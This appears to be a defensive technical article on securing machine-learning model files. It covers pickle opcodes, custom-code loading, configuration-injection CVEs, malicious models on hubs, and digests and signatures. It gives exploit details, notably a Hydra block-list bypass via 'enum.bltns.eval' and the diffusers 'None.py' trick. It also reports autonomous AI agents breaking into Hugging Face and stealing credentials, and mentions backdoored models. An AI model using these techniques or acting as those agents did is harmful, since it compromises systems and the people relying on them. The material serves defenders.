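# Securing machine-learning model files from registry to deployment: unsafe formats, digests, bills of materials and admission checks

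## What a model artifact contains and how it reaches a running system

A trained machine-learning model consists of a large collection of numbers, called weights, and the files a program needs to use them. To share a model, its developer saves it to disk and uploads it to a registry or hub, a service that stores and distributes models. The weights, configuration, tokenizer, chat template and any code distributed together as one model make up a model artifact. Other people download the artifact and load it into their own systems, which often hold passwords, access keys and customer data. Security engineers treat this route as a supply chain, much like the one for software libraries, because a change at any point along it can reach the machine that loads the model.

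Training a model from scratch takes significant resources, according to *PickleBall* (2025), a paper on loading models safely. Companies therefore reuse models that others have trained. Google (2025) describes the usual sequence in its announcement of a tool for signing models: one team trains a large foundation model, another fine-tunes it (continues the training on a narrower task), and an application team builds the result into a product. These teams may belong to different companies, and they pass the model along through a hub.

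Public model hubs are now too large for anyone to inspect by hand. In 2025 *PickleBall* put the number of models on Hugging Face, the best-known hub, at over 1.8 million. On 26 November 2026 Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories there. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), also reports a million datasets and 1.5 million small hosted applications. According to Hugging Face's summer survey, as summarised by the Chinese outlet 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), model repositories rose from 2.43 to 2.96 million in seven months, or about 2,500 a day. Downloads are heavily concentrated, with about 1.5% of the repositories accounting for 99.2% of them, while 85.6% of repositories have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total. A team that picks a popular model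 is less likely to get a crude fake, but a model's popularity is no evidence that its file hasn't changed since last month.

### What is in the repository

Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a repository as a version-controlled folder that can contain all of a user's files. Repositories are based on Git, the tool most programmers use to track versions of source code, and can hold more than weights. A repository for a language model typically holds the following.

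| Part | Typical file | Kind | What the loading software does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | `model.safetensors`, `pytorch_model.bin`, or a `.gguf` file | Numbers | Copies them into memory |
| Configuration | `config.json` | Settings | Reads the number and size of the layers and the type of model to build |
| Tokenizer | `tokenizer.json`, `tokenizer_config.json` | Settings | Splits text into the numbered pieces the model works on |
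| Chat template | `chat_template.jinja`, or an entry in another file | Program | Runs it before each reply to assemble the text the model reads |
| Custom model code | Python files, often `modeling_*.py` | Program | Imports and runs it, if the user permits |
| Model card | `README.md` | Text for people | Ignores it |

These kinds of file overlap more than their names suggest. Many weight files use pickle, Python's built-in serialisation format. A pickle file consists of instructions that can call functions while loading, so a file of numbers may also be a program. A settings file can also cause code to run. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found a model on Hugging Face named "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" that contained a credential stealer and no real weights. *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) describes one route in, an entry in `config.json`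 that pointed the loader to the attacker's Python files. These files ran before the loader had read any weights, if the user had enabled the option that permits code from the repository.

The chat template is a small program in the template language Jinja2, as Düzgün explains. It may be stored in `tokenizer_config.json` or in the metadata of a GGUF file (a single-file format common for models that people run on their own computers). Runtimes written in C++ execute it in a restricted engine without Python, so the usual tricks for reaching the operating system fail there. The template still controls the text that goes into the model, including text that the user never sees.

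### From the publisher to a running server

Suppose a team wants to serve a language model with 7 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, the weights take up 14 GB. The team found the model on a public hub and plans to run it on Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster.

Kubernetes runs programs from container images. A container image packages a program with the libraries and files it needs, so that the program starts in the same environment on any machine. A container is a running copy of an image, and the operating system keeps each container separate from the others.

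A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes starts and stops. It consists of one or more containers that run on the same machine, share a network address and can share disk space. A pod may include init containers, which do setup work and exit before the main container starts.

The model usually arrives separately from the container image, which carries the serving software. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) attributes this to the size of model files and to the fact that models are retrained on a different schedule from the serving code and produced by different people. The 14 GB of model files therefore bypass many of the checks applied to the image.

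That path begins with the publisher, who can put anything into the artifact and alter it later. Düzgün documents a case of both. The actor behind the Mir2k campaign uploaded two GGUF models with a Windows remote-access trojan after the last of the weights, where loaders never read. On 26 November 2026, the same actor rewrote the chat templates in both files so that each model would begin its answers with a command line for the user to run, which would unpack and start the trojan. The scan found five malicious models, all in the GGUF format, with 2,428 downloads between them. This count is not an estimate of how many hostile models of every kind the hub holds.

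An attacker who steals an honest publisher's password or access token gains that publisher's permissions and benefits from its reputation. The hub records the attacker's upload as another version from a known account. Teams that request the model by a branch name such as `main` then receive the new files, because a branch name is a mutable reference, which means the files it points to can change.

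The storage operator can change a model file without a publisher's account, because it stores and serves the bytes. An intruder on the operator's machines can do the same. Hugging Face had such an intruder in July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous AI agent system that got in through a malicious dataset, which ran code on a processing machine through a remote-code loader and a template in a configuration file. The agents then collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were involved (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models and advised users to replace their access tokens. The finding is reassuring, but it is an operator's account of its own storage, and a customer could check it only by comparing a fresh download with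 a record from before the break-in.

Many teams keep their own copy of a model between the hub and the cluster. In the running example, an engineer downloads the repository once and puts it in the company's object store, a service that stores large files and serves them to other machines over the network. Later changes at the hub don't reach the cluster until somebody refreshes the copy. However, any employee, script or build job with permission to write to the store can now change the files. If the hub was serving altered files when the engineer downloaded them, the company's copy contains the same alterations.

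The team serves the model with KServe, an open-source platform for running models on Kubernetes. The team writes a specification that gives the model's storage address, with a prefix such as `s3://` for an object store or `hf://` for Hugging Face. KServe adds an init container called the storage initializer to the pod. The initializer downloads the artifact to disk space that the pod's containers share, and the model server starts once the initializer has finished.

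Kliukovkin objects that the address is a mutable reference, that nothing compares the arriving bytes with an expected value, and that the download happens after Kubernetes has admitted the workload. If someone alters the files in the store, or poses as the store on the network and sends altered files, the pod will therefore serve them. Encrypted connections make the network attack difficult, but someone could still change the files at a company proxy that decrypts traffic for inspection.

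The exposure also recurs each time a new pod fetches the model. Kliukovkin timed a 14 GB artifact loaded from an object store inside the cluster and found a median of 137.8 seconds from a first start to the first prediction. A repeat start on the same machine took almost as long, 128.4 seconds, because this path keeps no local copy of the artifact. Two pods that load a model from the same address an hour apart may therefore hold different bytes.

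Then the server loads the model. It deserialises the weights, rebuilding objects in memory from the bytes in the file, and assembles the model that the configuration describes. Any code that the loader executes from the artifact runs at this point, inside the server's process and with the server's permissions. That code can read the credentials in the pod, open network connections and see customers' requests. Because the files are on a shared volume, an insider could also modify them after a check has passed, either through a malicious companion container or as an operator with permission to run commands inside the pod.

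Every defence of the artifact relies on some parts of the system being trustworthy. Kliukovkin trusts the deployment specification, the cluster's policies, the Kubernetes control plane, the machine, its container software and the other containers in the pod, and treats remote storage and the network as hostile. The same division suits the running example, where the hostile parties are the publisher, anyone who steals the publisher's account and insiders who can write to the internal store. Cluster administrators must be trusted, because someone who can edit the specification can name a different model without forging a file.

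### Three questions about the same file

A team that has the 14 GB of model files can ask whether they contain the bytes it chose, who made them, and what they will do when loaded. Each question needs different evidence, and two cryptographic tools provide most of it for the first two.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length value called a digest. Changing a single bit of the file changes the digest, and for a sound function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same digest. A team that recorded the digest of the model it tested can later check that a copy contains exactly the same bytes, wherever the copy came from.

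A signer computes a digital signature from a model's digest and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key vouched for the model's exact bytes. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the goal as confirming that a user has the model its creators intended.

Creators can intend harm, however, and a signature, in Kliukovkin's phrase, verifies "provenance, not intent". In the case of the Mir2k files, a team that had recorded a digest while the templates were still harmless would have caught the later rewrite, because it changed the file. But the original file the team had chosen and stored would still have been a trojan. Both signatures would have verified if the actor had signed both versions, so someone had to inspect the file's contents to learn what it could do.

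### Code in the file and behaviour in the weights

Loading a model file carries two dangers that call for different defences, and Google's account of the supply chain distinguishes them. An attacker can exploit the serialisation format so that the saved model runs arbitrary code. An attacker can also alter the model itself, by changing weights slightly to shift its behaviour or by building in a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on specific inputs.

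Code in the file runs when the file is loaded, before anyone sends a prompt, and has whatever access the server has. Harmful behaviour in the weights causes damage only when a person or another program acts on the model's outputs, such as a wrong classification or insecure source code. That damage can be severe if the model operates tools. A poisoned chat template is also code in the artifact, but it does its harm through the text the model reads and writes.

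The subject here is code execution at load time and the programs that ship with the weights. Backdoored weights are a separate field of research with its own methods, because a file format can prevent code execution by having no instruction that calls code but can't prevent a backdoor, since a backdoored weight is a number like any other. Digests and signatures offer some protection against both because they expose changes made after signing. Google estimates that signing a model during training and verifying it before every later use would prevent most of the tampering in its supply chain diagram, assuming nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. A model whose makers unknowingly trained it on poisoned data would still pass every check.

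## How loading a pickle file can run code

A Python program keeps its data in memory as objects, which may contain or share other objects, or belong to classes the programmer defined. When Python loads a pickle file, it carries out the file's instructions one by one to rebuild these objects. The manual page for Python's *pickle* module warns that the module is not secure and that nobody should load pickle data from an untrusted source.

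### The pickle machine

The instructions in a pickle file are called opcodes. Each is one byte long, and some are followed by an argument, such as a number or a piece of text. The part of Python that executes them is called the pickle machine. It works mainly with a stack, a pile of objects, and most opcodes add or remove objects at the top. It also has a memo, a numbered list of objects that later opcodes use again. The memo lets two parts of a model that shared an object before saving still share it after loading.

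Comments in the source code of pickletools, Python's own module for inspecting pickle files, describe the machine that runs a pickle file's opcodes. It has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. It executes each opcode once, from first to last, and at `STOP` it returns the object at the top of the stack. The machine can't do much by itself, but a few of its opcodes act on the surrounding Python program. They can import a callable (such as a function or class), call it, or change an object.

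| Opcode | What it uses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL` | A module name and an object name, written in the file after the opcode | Imports the module and puts the named function or class on the stack |
| `STACK_GLOBAL` | The same two names, taken from the stack | Does the same as `GLOBAL` |
| `REDUCE` | A callable and its arguments, taken from the stack | Calls the callable and puts the result on the stack |
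| `NEWOBJ` | A class and its arguments, taken from the stack | Calls the class's `__new__` method to create an object |
| `BUILD` | An object and its saved state, taken from the stack | Restores the state of the object |

`GLOBAL` and `STACK_GLOBAL` find callables by name. According to Python's documentation, a pickle file stores a function as its name and the name of its module, without its code, so the computer that loads the file must already have the module. That requirement offers little protection, because every Python installation includes functions that start other programs, delete files and open network connections. Every installation also includes `exec`, which runs text as Python code, so a pickle file can carry an entire program as a string. Importing a module can also run code, because Python executes the module's top-level statements the first time a program imports it.

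By default, the unpickler imports any class or function named in the file. A program can replace this lookup with one that rejects unapproved names, which is the principle behind restricted loaders such as PyTorch's weights-only unpickler.

The `REDUCE` opcode calls an imported function. It takes the function and a tuple (a fixed sequence of values) from the stack and passes the tuple's values to the function as arguments. The `NEWOBJ` opcode only creates an object of a given class, usually an empty one.

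`BUILD` then fills in the object's saved state. If the class has a `__setstate__` method, `BUILD` calls that method, which can run any code its programmer wrote. Otherwise `BUILD` copies the saved values into the object's attributes. A file can also apply `BUILD`, or the opcodes that add items to lists and dictionaries, to an imported object and so change part of the running program outside the model. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a scanner for pickle files, describes a file that edits one of Python's internal lookup tables. A later opcode fetches a function from the table by number, so the file doesn't import that function directly.

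Early versions of Python had a partial safeguard. According to comments in Android's copy of the code, `REDUCE` used to reject an ordinary function unless it was registered as a safe constructor or marked as safe. The developers removed these checks in Python 2.3, released in 2003. They wrote that nobody had done enough security analysis to support a promise of safety, and that no use of pickle justified the effort.

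### What the `__reduce__` method puts in the file

Python usually generates the opcodes when it saves an object, and a class's author can control them by defining a `__reduce__` method. The method usually returns a tuple of two to six items. The first is a callable, the second is a tuple of arguments for it, and the optional third is state for `BUILD` to restore. Python writes the callable's name and the arguments into the file, followed by `REDUCE`.

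*PickleBall* gives a benign example in which a library has a class for tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up a model. The class's `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights from disk, together with a filename. When someone loads the saved object, the pickle virtual machine calls that function with that filename and puts the resulting tensor on its stack.

Python doesn't check that the callable is related to the object. The class below returns the `print` function, which displays text on the screen.

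```python
class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("hello",))
```

Saving a `Greeting` object produces a file containing the name `print` and the text `hello`. The file contains neither the class nor its `__reduce__` method, because the method ran on the author's computer when the object was saved. Loading the file doesn't require a copy of the class.

### A harmless file, opcode by opcode

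Python normally adds some opcodes for the memo and for faster reading. Without them, the saved `Greeting` is 30 bytes long:

```python
b"\x80\x04\x8c\x08builtins\x8c\x05print\x93\x8c\x05hello\x85R."
```

The table shows what the machine does with these bytes. The first column gives each opcode's position in the file, and the last column lists the stack from bottom to top.

| Byte | Opcode | Stack afterwards |
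|---|---|---|
| 0 | `PROTO 4` | empty |
| 2 | `SHORT_BINUNICODE 'builtins'` | `'builtins'` |
| 12 | `SHORT_BINUNICODE 'print'` | `'builtins'`, `'print'` |
| 19 | `STACK_GLOBAL` | the function `print` |
| 20 | `SHORT_BINUNICODE 'hello'` | the function `print`, `'hello'` |
| 27 | `TUPLE1` | the function `print`, `('hello',)` |
| 28 | `REDUCE` | `None` |
| 29 | `STOP` | empty |

`PROTO` gives the version of the format, and `SHORT_BINUNICODE` puts a short string on the stack. `STACK_GLOBAL` replaces the two names on the stack with the function they refer to. An older file would use `GLOBAL` here, with both names written directly after the opcode. `TUPLE1` wraps the word in a one-item tuple because `REDUCE` needs its arguments in a tuple.

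At byte 28 the machine calls `print('hello')`, and `hello` appears on the screen. `print` returns `None`, Python's empty value, and `STOP` passes it to the program as the loaded object. A program that expected a model will probably fail when it tries to use `None`, but the code has already run by then.

With a real model file, the call also happens inside the loading function, before the program receives the model. Measuring the model's accuracy, counting its layers or checking its class would therefore come too late to prevent the call.

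The file can still deliver a working model, because `STOP` returns only the top item of the stack. A file can make its call first, leave the result at the bottom and then rebuild the model on top of it. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, tested this on models from Hugging Face by adding a call that wrote one word to a text file, then saving each model again and loading it. The call ran in 8,190 of 8,604 pickle-based files (95%). Most failures came from missing libraries or wrong versions of them. Their overall figure of 96% also includes formats in which the victim has to run the planted text with a separate command, so it overstates how many files would run code on loading alone.

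The experiment shows that anyone who can rewrite a pickle-based model can almost always add a call to it. The 95% figure is not the share of files that were already dangerous when the researchers found them.

If the digest of the 30 bytes above matches the one on the publisher's page, the team has the publisher's file, but loading it still calls `print`.

Hashing the file again after deployment wouldn't reveal what the call did to the model either, because the call can alter the model in memory without changing the file on disk. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* describes a technique in which code that runs during loading changes some of the model's weights or replaces some of its functions. In one demonstration, the company's engineers altered the language model GPT-2-XL so that it recommended drinking bleach as a cure for flu. The code for such an attack can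 add less than 0.1% to the size of the file. The engineers' code altered the model only if the computer was set to certain time zones, so a test in one country could miss an attack on users in another.

### Model formats that contain pickle

Many model files contain pickle data but have a different file extension. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, saves them with `torch.save`, which normally writes a ZIP archive, usually ending in `.pt`, `.pth` or `.bin`. An entry in the archive named `data.pkl` holds the pickle instructions, and other entries hold the weights as raw numbers. When the machine reaches a reference to weights, PyTorch fetches the numbers from the matching entry. If the team's 14 GB model came in this form, nearly all of its bytes would be raw numbers, and a comparatively tiny pickle program would control how the loader assembled them.

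Joblib, a common choice for models from the scikit-learn library, extends pickle to handle large arrays more efficiently. Dill adds support for kinds of functions that pickle can't save. A checkpoint from NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit is a TAR archive with a pickle-based PyTorch file inside. All these formats inherit pickle's ability to call functions.

Researchers disagree about whether files from NumPy, the standard Python package for numerical arrays, are safe. Casey and colleagues classify them as unsafe, while Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) classify them as secure in *Models Are Codes*. The risk depends on what the array contains. An ordinary `.npy` file holds numbers and doesn't need pickle, but NumPy uses pickle to save arrays of arbitrary Python objects. Since 2019, its loading function has refused such arrays unless the user sets `allow_pickle=True`.

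A file's extension is weak evidence of its format. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) gives the example of a `.bin` file, which may be a ZIP archive with pickle inside, a bare series of pickle opcodes, or an archive in TorchScript, PyTorch's format for models that run without Python.

Libraries adopted pickle because it came with Python and could save almost anything. A researcher who interrupts a training run wants to keep the weights, the model's architecture and the training state, and pickle can store them all in one step. Casey and colleagues point out that the safetensors format stores the weights but not the architecture or the training state. Old pickle files also remain readable, because Python's developers never change the meaning of a pickle opcode.

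According to *PickleBall*, many developers still use pickle because they know PyTorch, and converting a model to another format can cause problems. Publishers who convert a model often leave the pickle copy in the repository for people with older software. A team may therefore download a pickle file it doesn't intend to use along with the safer one.

### Two surveys of how common pickle is

In March 2025, *PickleBall* surveyed 16,661 Hugging Face repositories of any age with at least 1,000 downloads a month. It identified formats by file extension and found pickle in 44.9% of the repositories. Repositories with only pickle models had more than 400 million monthly downloads, and those with both pickle and safetensors files had about 1.7 billion, although a download from a mixed repository doesn't mean that anyone loaded the pickle copy.

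Qin and colleagues looked only at newer repositories in their October 2026 paper, which covers 10,023 created between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They first collected 10,125 files whose extensions suggested pickle. Hugging Face's pickle scanner had already produced a valid result for 8,859 of these, and they accepted this as confirmation that the files used pickle.

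They checked the remaining 1,266 files themselves. They tried to load the PyTorch files in an isolated container, opened the NumPy files in a mode that refuses pickle, and looked inside the NeMo archives. Of these, 685 used pickle, 580 did not, and one was inaccessible. In total they counted 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 repositories, or 9.3% of those surveyed.

These figures do not by themselves show that pickle's share fell from 44.9% to 9.3%. *PickleBall*'s sample includes popular models from earlier years, some of them older than safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022. A model from 2021 that still has a million downloads a month would count in *PickleBall*'s survey, but Qin and colleagues would exclude it because of its age.

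The two teams also tested for pickle in different ways, but this probably explains little of the gap, and the age of the repositories is the likelier cause. Counting by file ending produces some false matches, since not every `.bin` file contains pickle, but only about 6% of the files that Qin and colleagues suspected from their endings turned out not to need pickle.

The low share among new repositories suggests that publishers of popular models now choose pickle less often than earlier publishers did, but measuring a fall would require applying the same test to the same kind of sample at both dates. For a team choosing among popular models of any age, 44.9% is the better guide, even though it is 21 months old.

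### Malicious pickle files on public hubs

Large searches of Hugging Face have found small numbers of malicious models. In 2024 Casey and colleagues loaded 12,973 model files in an isolated container and recorded the functions and system calls each one used. Their tool flagged 86 files, and on inspection 14 were deliberately malicious. Nine opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that gives the attacker a command line. Three opened a web browser and printed a message, one listed the files in a folder, and one printed "pwnd!". The other five look more like tests of the technique than attempts to steal anything.

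Zhao and colleagues searched many more models, using a copy of Hugging Face kept by the Chinese financial company Ant Group. Over three months they examined 705,991 models and identified 91 as malicious, 76 of which used pickle or a related format. They also found nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. Some payloads in the models and scripts gave attackers remote control of the victim's computer, stole credentials or collected system information. Researchers had written others as proofs of concept.

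A demonstration can be hard to tell from an attack. One account in Zhao and colleagues' study had uploaded ten models with a "for research use" label and a warning not to download them, but the models' reverse shells connected to outside servers at addresses in countries including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland.

Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes an attack that used several PyTorch files from one Hugging Face account. Loading the files ran a system command that led to the download of a remote-access trojan, a program that lets an attacker operate the computer from elsewhere. The trojan contacted its operator through Cloudflare Tunnel, a legitimate service that hid the location of the attacker's server. Two of the files were only 495 bytes long, far too small for a useful model, and Hugging Face was already showing a warning about the files when Rapid7 examined them. An attacker could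 have put the same command in a full-size model.

In the most recent search, Ali and Case ran 145,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and watched their behaviour. They reported 41 malicious models on Hugging Face and described two as real-world malware. One opened a reverse shell and went undetected for three days, by which time it had 108 downloads. The other gathered information about the computer and sent it to an outside server. Their tool handles 36 formats, so the 41 may include models in formats other than pickle.

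Casey and colleagues' finds made up about one in 900 of the files they examined, Zhao and colleagues' about one in 7,800 models, and Ali and Case's about one in 2,600 of the Hugging Face models they examined. The teams chose their samples differently and used different detectors, so the differences don't show a trend. The counts leave out any file that a detector missed or that the hub had removed before the search.

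A team that picks one popular model is therefore unlikely to get a malicious pickle file by chance, but a single file that opens a reverse shell would give an attacker the same access as the model server.

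## Code that arrives beside the weights: custom model classes, configuration files and library flaws

A repository without pickle files can still run code on the computer that loads it. Weights need a program that defines how to combine them. The loading library usually provides that program, but some publishers include their own in the repository. Code can also arrive inside model formats that store functions, or through configuration entries that a library turns into function calls.

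### How Transformers runs a repository's own code

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading language models and many other kinds, includes Python classes for the architectures in common use. For these models, `config.json` only has to give the architecture's name and dimensions. A newly invented architecture has no class in the library, so its publisher supplies the Python code with the weights. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, point out that every user would otherwise have to rebuild the architecture by hand. The configuration file then names the class to use:

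```json
{
  "model_type": "example",
  "auto_map": {
    "AutoModelForCausalLM": "modeling_example.ExampleModel"
  }
}
```

Programs use the general-purpose class `AutoModelForCausalLM` to load text-generating models. The `auto_map` entry redirects that class to `ExampleModel`, which is defined in the repository's own `modeling_example.py`.

When a program calls `from_pretrained` with the repository's name, the library downloads the configuration and finds this entry. If the user has given permission, the library downloads the Python file, stores it in a local cache and imports it, which executes the file's top-level statements. The library then creates an `ExampleModel`, which runs the setup code in that class, and copies the weights into it. A data-only weight file doesn't prevent any of this code from running, because the publisher's code runs before the library reads any weights.

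The user allows the library to run the publisher's code by setting `trust_remote_code=True`. Otherwise, the library stops with an error or a prompt. The code then has the same access as any other program the user starts, and none of the five hubs that Siddiq and colleagues studied isolates it. They also read 612 developer discussions about this option and its PyTorch counterpart. Many users believed that `trust_remote_code` only allowed the library to load metadata, and others confused it with choosing a revision of the repository.

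Nobody is present on a cluster to answer a prompt about running a model's custom code, so an engineer who needs such a model allows the code once, in the server's start-up arguments. That setting applies to every pod that starts afterwards. If the server loads the model by branch name, the setting also covers any code that the publisher later adds to that branch.

### How many repositories carry custom code

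Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, two other large hubs. They counted a repository if it had the hub's `custom_code` tag or contained a file whose name suggested custom code, such as `hubconf.py` or one beginning with `modeling_`. Some of the models counted may therefore load without their custom code, for instance because Transformers has since added their architecture.

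The low percentage also weights every repository equally, regardless of how often it is downloaded. The study's example of a repository with custom code is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models of 2025. Text-generation models made up 64.4% of the custom-code repositories on Hugging Face, so a team looking for a language model, as in the running example, is more likely to encounter custom code than the overall percentage suggests.

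The number of new repositories with custom code peaked at 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues attribute this to the release of Llama 4 and Qwen3 that month, but Qwen3 came out on 29 April, too late to explain much of the peak.

The researchers also collected 128,487 Python files from the five hubs and found that 67,009 of them could run during loading. Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for risky patterns, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings there were `assert` statements, a minor matter of style. Semgrep, a similar tool, flagged 4.6%, with more serious findings, including 1,737 cases of unsafe deserialisation. A repository with safetensors weights may therefore still contain Python code that opens a pickle file. Bandit also issued 3,803 warnings about unsafe downloads from the hub. Such code can fetch more files while it runs,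 and a reviewer who reads only the repository won't see them.

These figures are not counts of malicious repositories. The researchers searched for known malware signatures and found matches in 7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 83% of the matches were for a signature that identifies a 3D graphics format. They also ran four scanners that hubs use on model files, including PickleScan, which reported nothing in the code that could run when a model loads. These scanners mainly inspect serialised model files, so a clean result is weak evidence that a repository's Python code is safe.

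### Model formats that can contain functions

Some model formats other than pickle can store a program along with the weights. Keras, a library for building neural networks, has a Lambda layer that can apply any Python function. When the model is saved, Keras writes the function's compiled code into the file. Loading the file rebuilds the function, and Keras may call it while reconstructing the network. Current versions refuse to load Lambda layers unless the user turns off the `safe_mode` setting.

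Before Keras 3.9, an attacker could edit the configuration inside a `.keras` file to name an arbitrary Python function, and Keras would call it even with `safe_mode` on. This vulnerability is publicly recorded as CVE-2025-1550.

TorchScript stores a model as code in a restricted subset of Python, which PyTorch's interpreter runs. This code can't import Python modules freely, but it can use operations that read and write files. TensorFlow's SavedModel format has a similar weakness, because it stores a graph of TensorFlow operations that can include reading or overwriting files on the server. Most of a graph's operations run when the server handles a request, but a graph can also have an initialisation step that runs when the model is loaded. PyTorch's and TensorFlow's developers advise users to treat models from strangers as programs.

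ONNX is a format for moving models between libraries. An ONNX file describes a model as a graph of standard operators, and each runtime has its own code for them. A publisher who needs something else can use a custom operator. The file then contains only the operator's name, and the code is in a separate compiled library that the user must register with the runtime. Opening the ONNX file alone can't run that code. But registering a compiled library from the same repository lets the publisher's code run with the server's full permissions, and compiled code is much harder to review than Python.

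### Configuration entries that call any function

In January 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a route that needs neither a code-bearing format nor `trust_remote_code`. Three Python libraries for AI models read settings from a model's metadata and passed them to Hydra, a configuration tool maintained by Meta. Hydra has a function called `instantiate` that builds an object from a description such as this:

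```yaml
_target_: builtins.print
_args_: ["hello"]
```

The libraries' developers used `instantiate` to create parts of a model, such as layers, and expected `_target_` to name one of their own classes. But `instantiate` accepts any callable. The two lines above call `print('hello')`, as the 30-byte pickle file did. With `exec` in place of `print`, they would run any Python code in the string.

NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit was vulnerable through the `model_config.yaml` file in its archives, and Unit 42 traced the flaw to at least 2020. More than 700 models on Hugging Face use NeMo's archive format. The other two libraries worked only with safetensors files. Salesforce's Uni2TS, for forecasting time series, read the description from `config.json`. FlexTok, an image library from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, could also read it from the safetensors file's metadata. In both cases the safetensors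 format worked as designed, and the flaw was in the library, which turned the text it read into a function call.

NVIDIA fixed the NeMo flaw (CVE-2025-23304) in version 2.3.2, and Salesforce fixed the Uni2TS flaw (CVE-2026-22584) on 31 July 2025. Both companies rated the flaws High. The FlexTok developers changed their code in June 2025. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no attacks using these flaws.

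Hydra's fix is weaker than NVIDIA's. Hydra's maintainers added a block-list of dangerous names such as `builtins.exec`, but Unit 42 bypassed it by referring to a blocked function by an unlisted name. Python's `enum` module imports `builtins` as `bltns`, so `enum.bltns.eval` reaches `eval` without matching the list. The maintainers warn users in Hydra's documentation not to rely on the list alone. NVIDIA's fix requires an approved prefix, then imports the target and checks what it is. It rejects `nemo.core.classes.common.os.system`, which starts like part of NeMo but refers to Python's function for running system commands.

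Patching these libraries doesn't fix any others that pass untrusted metadata to Hydra's `instantiate`. In October 2025 Unit 42 counted over a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way. Those libraries aren't necessarily vulnerable, because a program can use Hydra without passing untrusted metadata to `instantiate`. A team that loads a model through a small research library has to check how that library uses Hydra, if it does.

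### When the consent check failed

`trust_remote_code` protects users only if the library checks it before every import of a repository's code. In 2026, researchers reported several cases in which Hugging Face's own libraries skipped this check.

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, with about seven million downloads a month. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, showed that the library checked for custom code during the download but chose which code to import in a later step. Any code that the check missed but the later step imported would run without the user's consent.

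An attacker could bypass the download check in diffusers with a file named `None.py`. If the user hadn't requested a custom pipeline (the program that assembles a model's components), the loading step converted Python's empty value `None` into the filename `None.py` and looked for that file, which the download check didn't do. The attacker's file could also use a standard diffusers pipeline, so that the victim received a working model and saw nothing unusual. The flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2026-44827*, lists version 0.37.0 as affected.

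A second flaw depended on timing (CVE-2026-45804). Diffusers fetched the configuration in one request and the remaining files in another, and by default each request took the newest version of the repository. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests could pass the check with a harmless configuration and then deliver a malicious one. The gap was about 0.3 seconds in Zaban and Shani's tests, too short to hit a chosen victim reliably. But an attacker who repeatedly made and undid the change in a popular repository could catch some of the people downloading it. The attack fails against anyone who requests a fixed revision or already has all the files.

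The GitHub user Vancir reported three related flaws in diffusers, which share the identifier CVE-2026-44513. Two of them affected people who loaded a model from a local folder, where the download check never ran. In one, a custom component in the folder was enough to run code. A team using an old version of diffusers to serve an image model from an internal copy could therefore have run the publisher's code even with `trust_remote_code` off.

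Hugging Face fixed all of these flaws in diffusers 0.38.0 by moving the check to the step that imports the code. Zaban and Shani reported a similar timing flaw in Transformers that affects users who have already given consent. The library can read a configuration file and then fetch a newer version of the Python file. It prints a warning but still runs the new code. Hugging Face has acknowledged the flaw, and pinning the revision prevents it.

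Exploiting the Transformers flaw that attracted most attention in June (CVE-2026-4372) required no consent from the user and no unusual timing. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains that an attacker only had to add a field named `_attn_implementation_internal` to `config.json`. The field affects which kernel the library uses to calculate attention. A kernel here is a small optimised routine, usually for a graphics processor, and a separate package called `kernels` can download one from the hub. If the field was set to an attacker's kernel, an ordinary call to `from_pretrained` fetched and ran the attacker's code, even with `trust_remote_code=False`.

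According to Pluto Security, the flaw affects versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines with the `kernels` package. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports Pluto's estimate that users downloaded these versions 232 million times in six months. The number of exposed machines must be far smaller, because automated builds download the same library repeatedly and many machines lack the package. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Upgrading to 5.3.0 or later avoids the flaw whichever range is correct.

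Severity scores are a poor guide to which of these flaws to fix first. The usual scale, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10, with High starting at 7.0 and Critical at 9.0. The text of OSV's entry describes the flaw as critical, but its score is 7.8, which is High.

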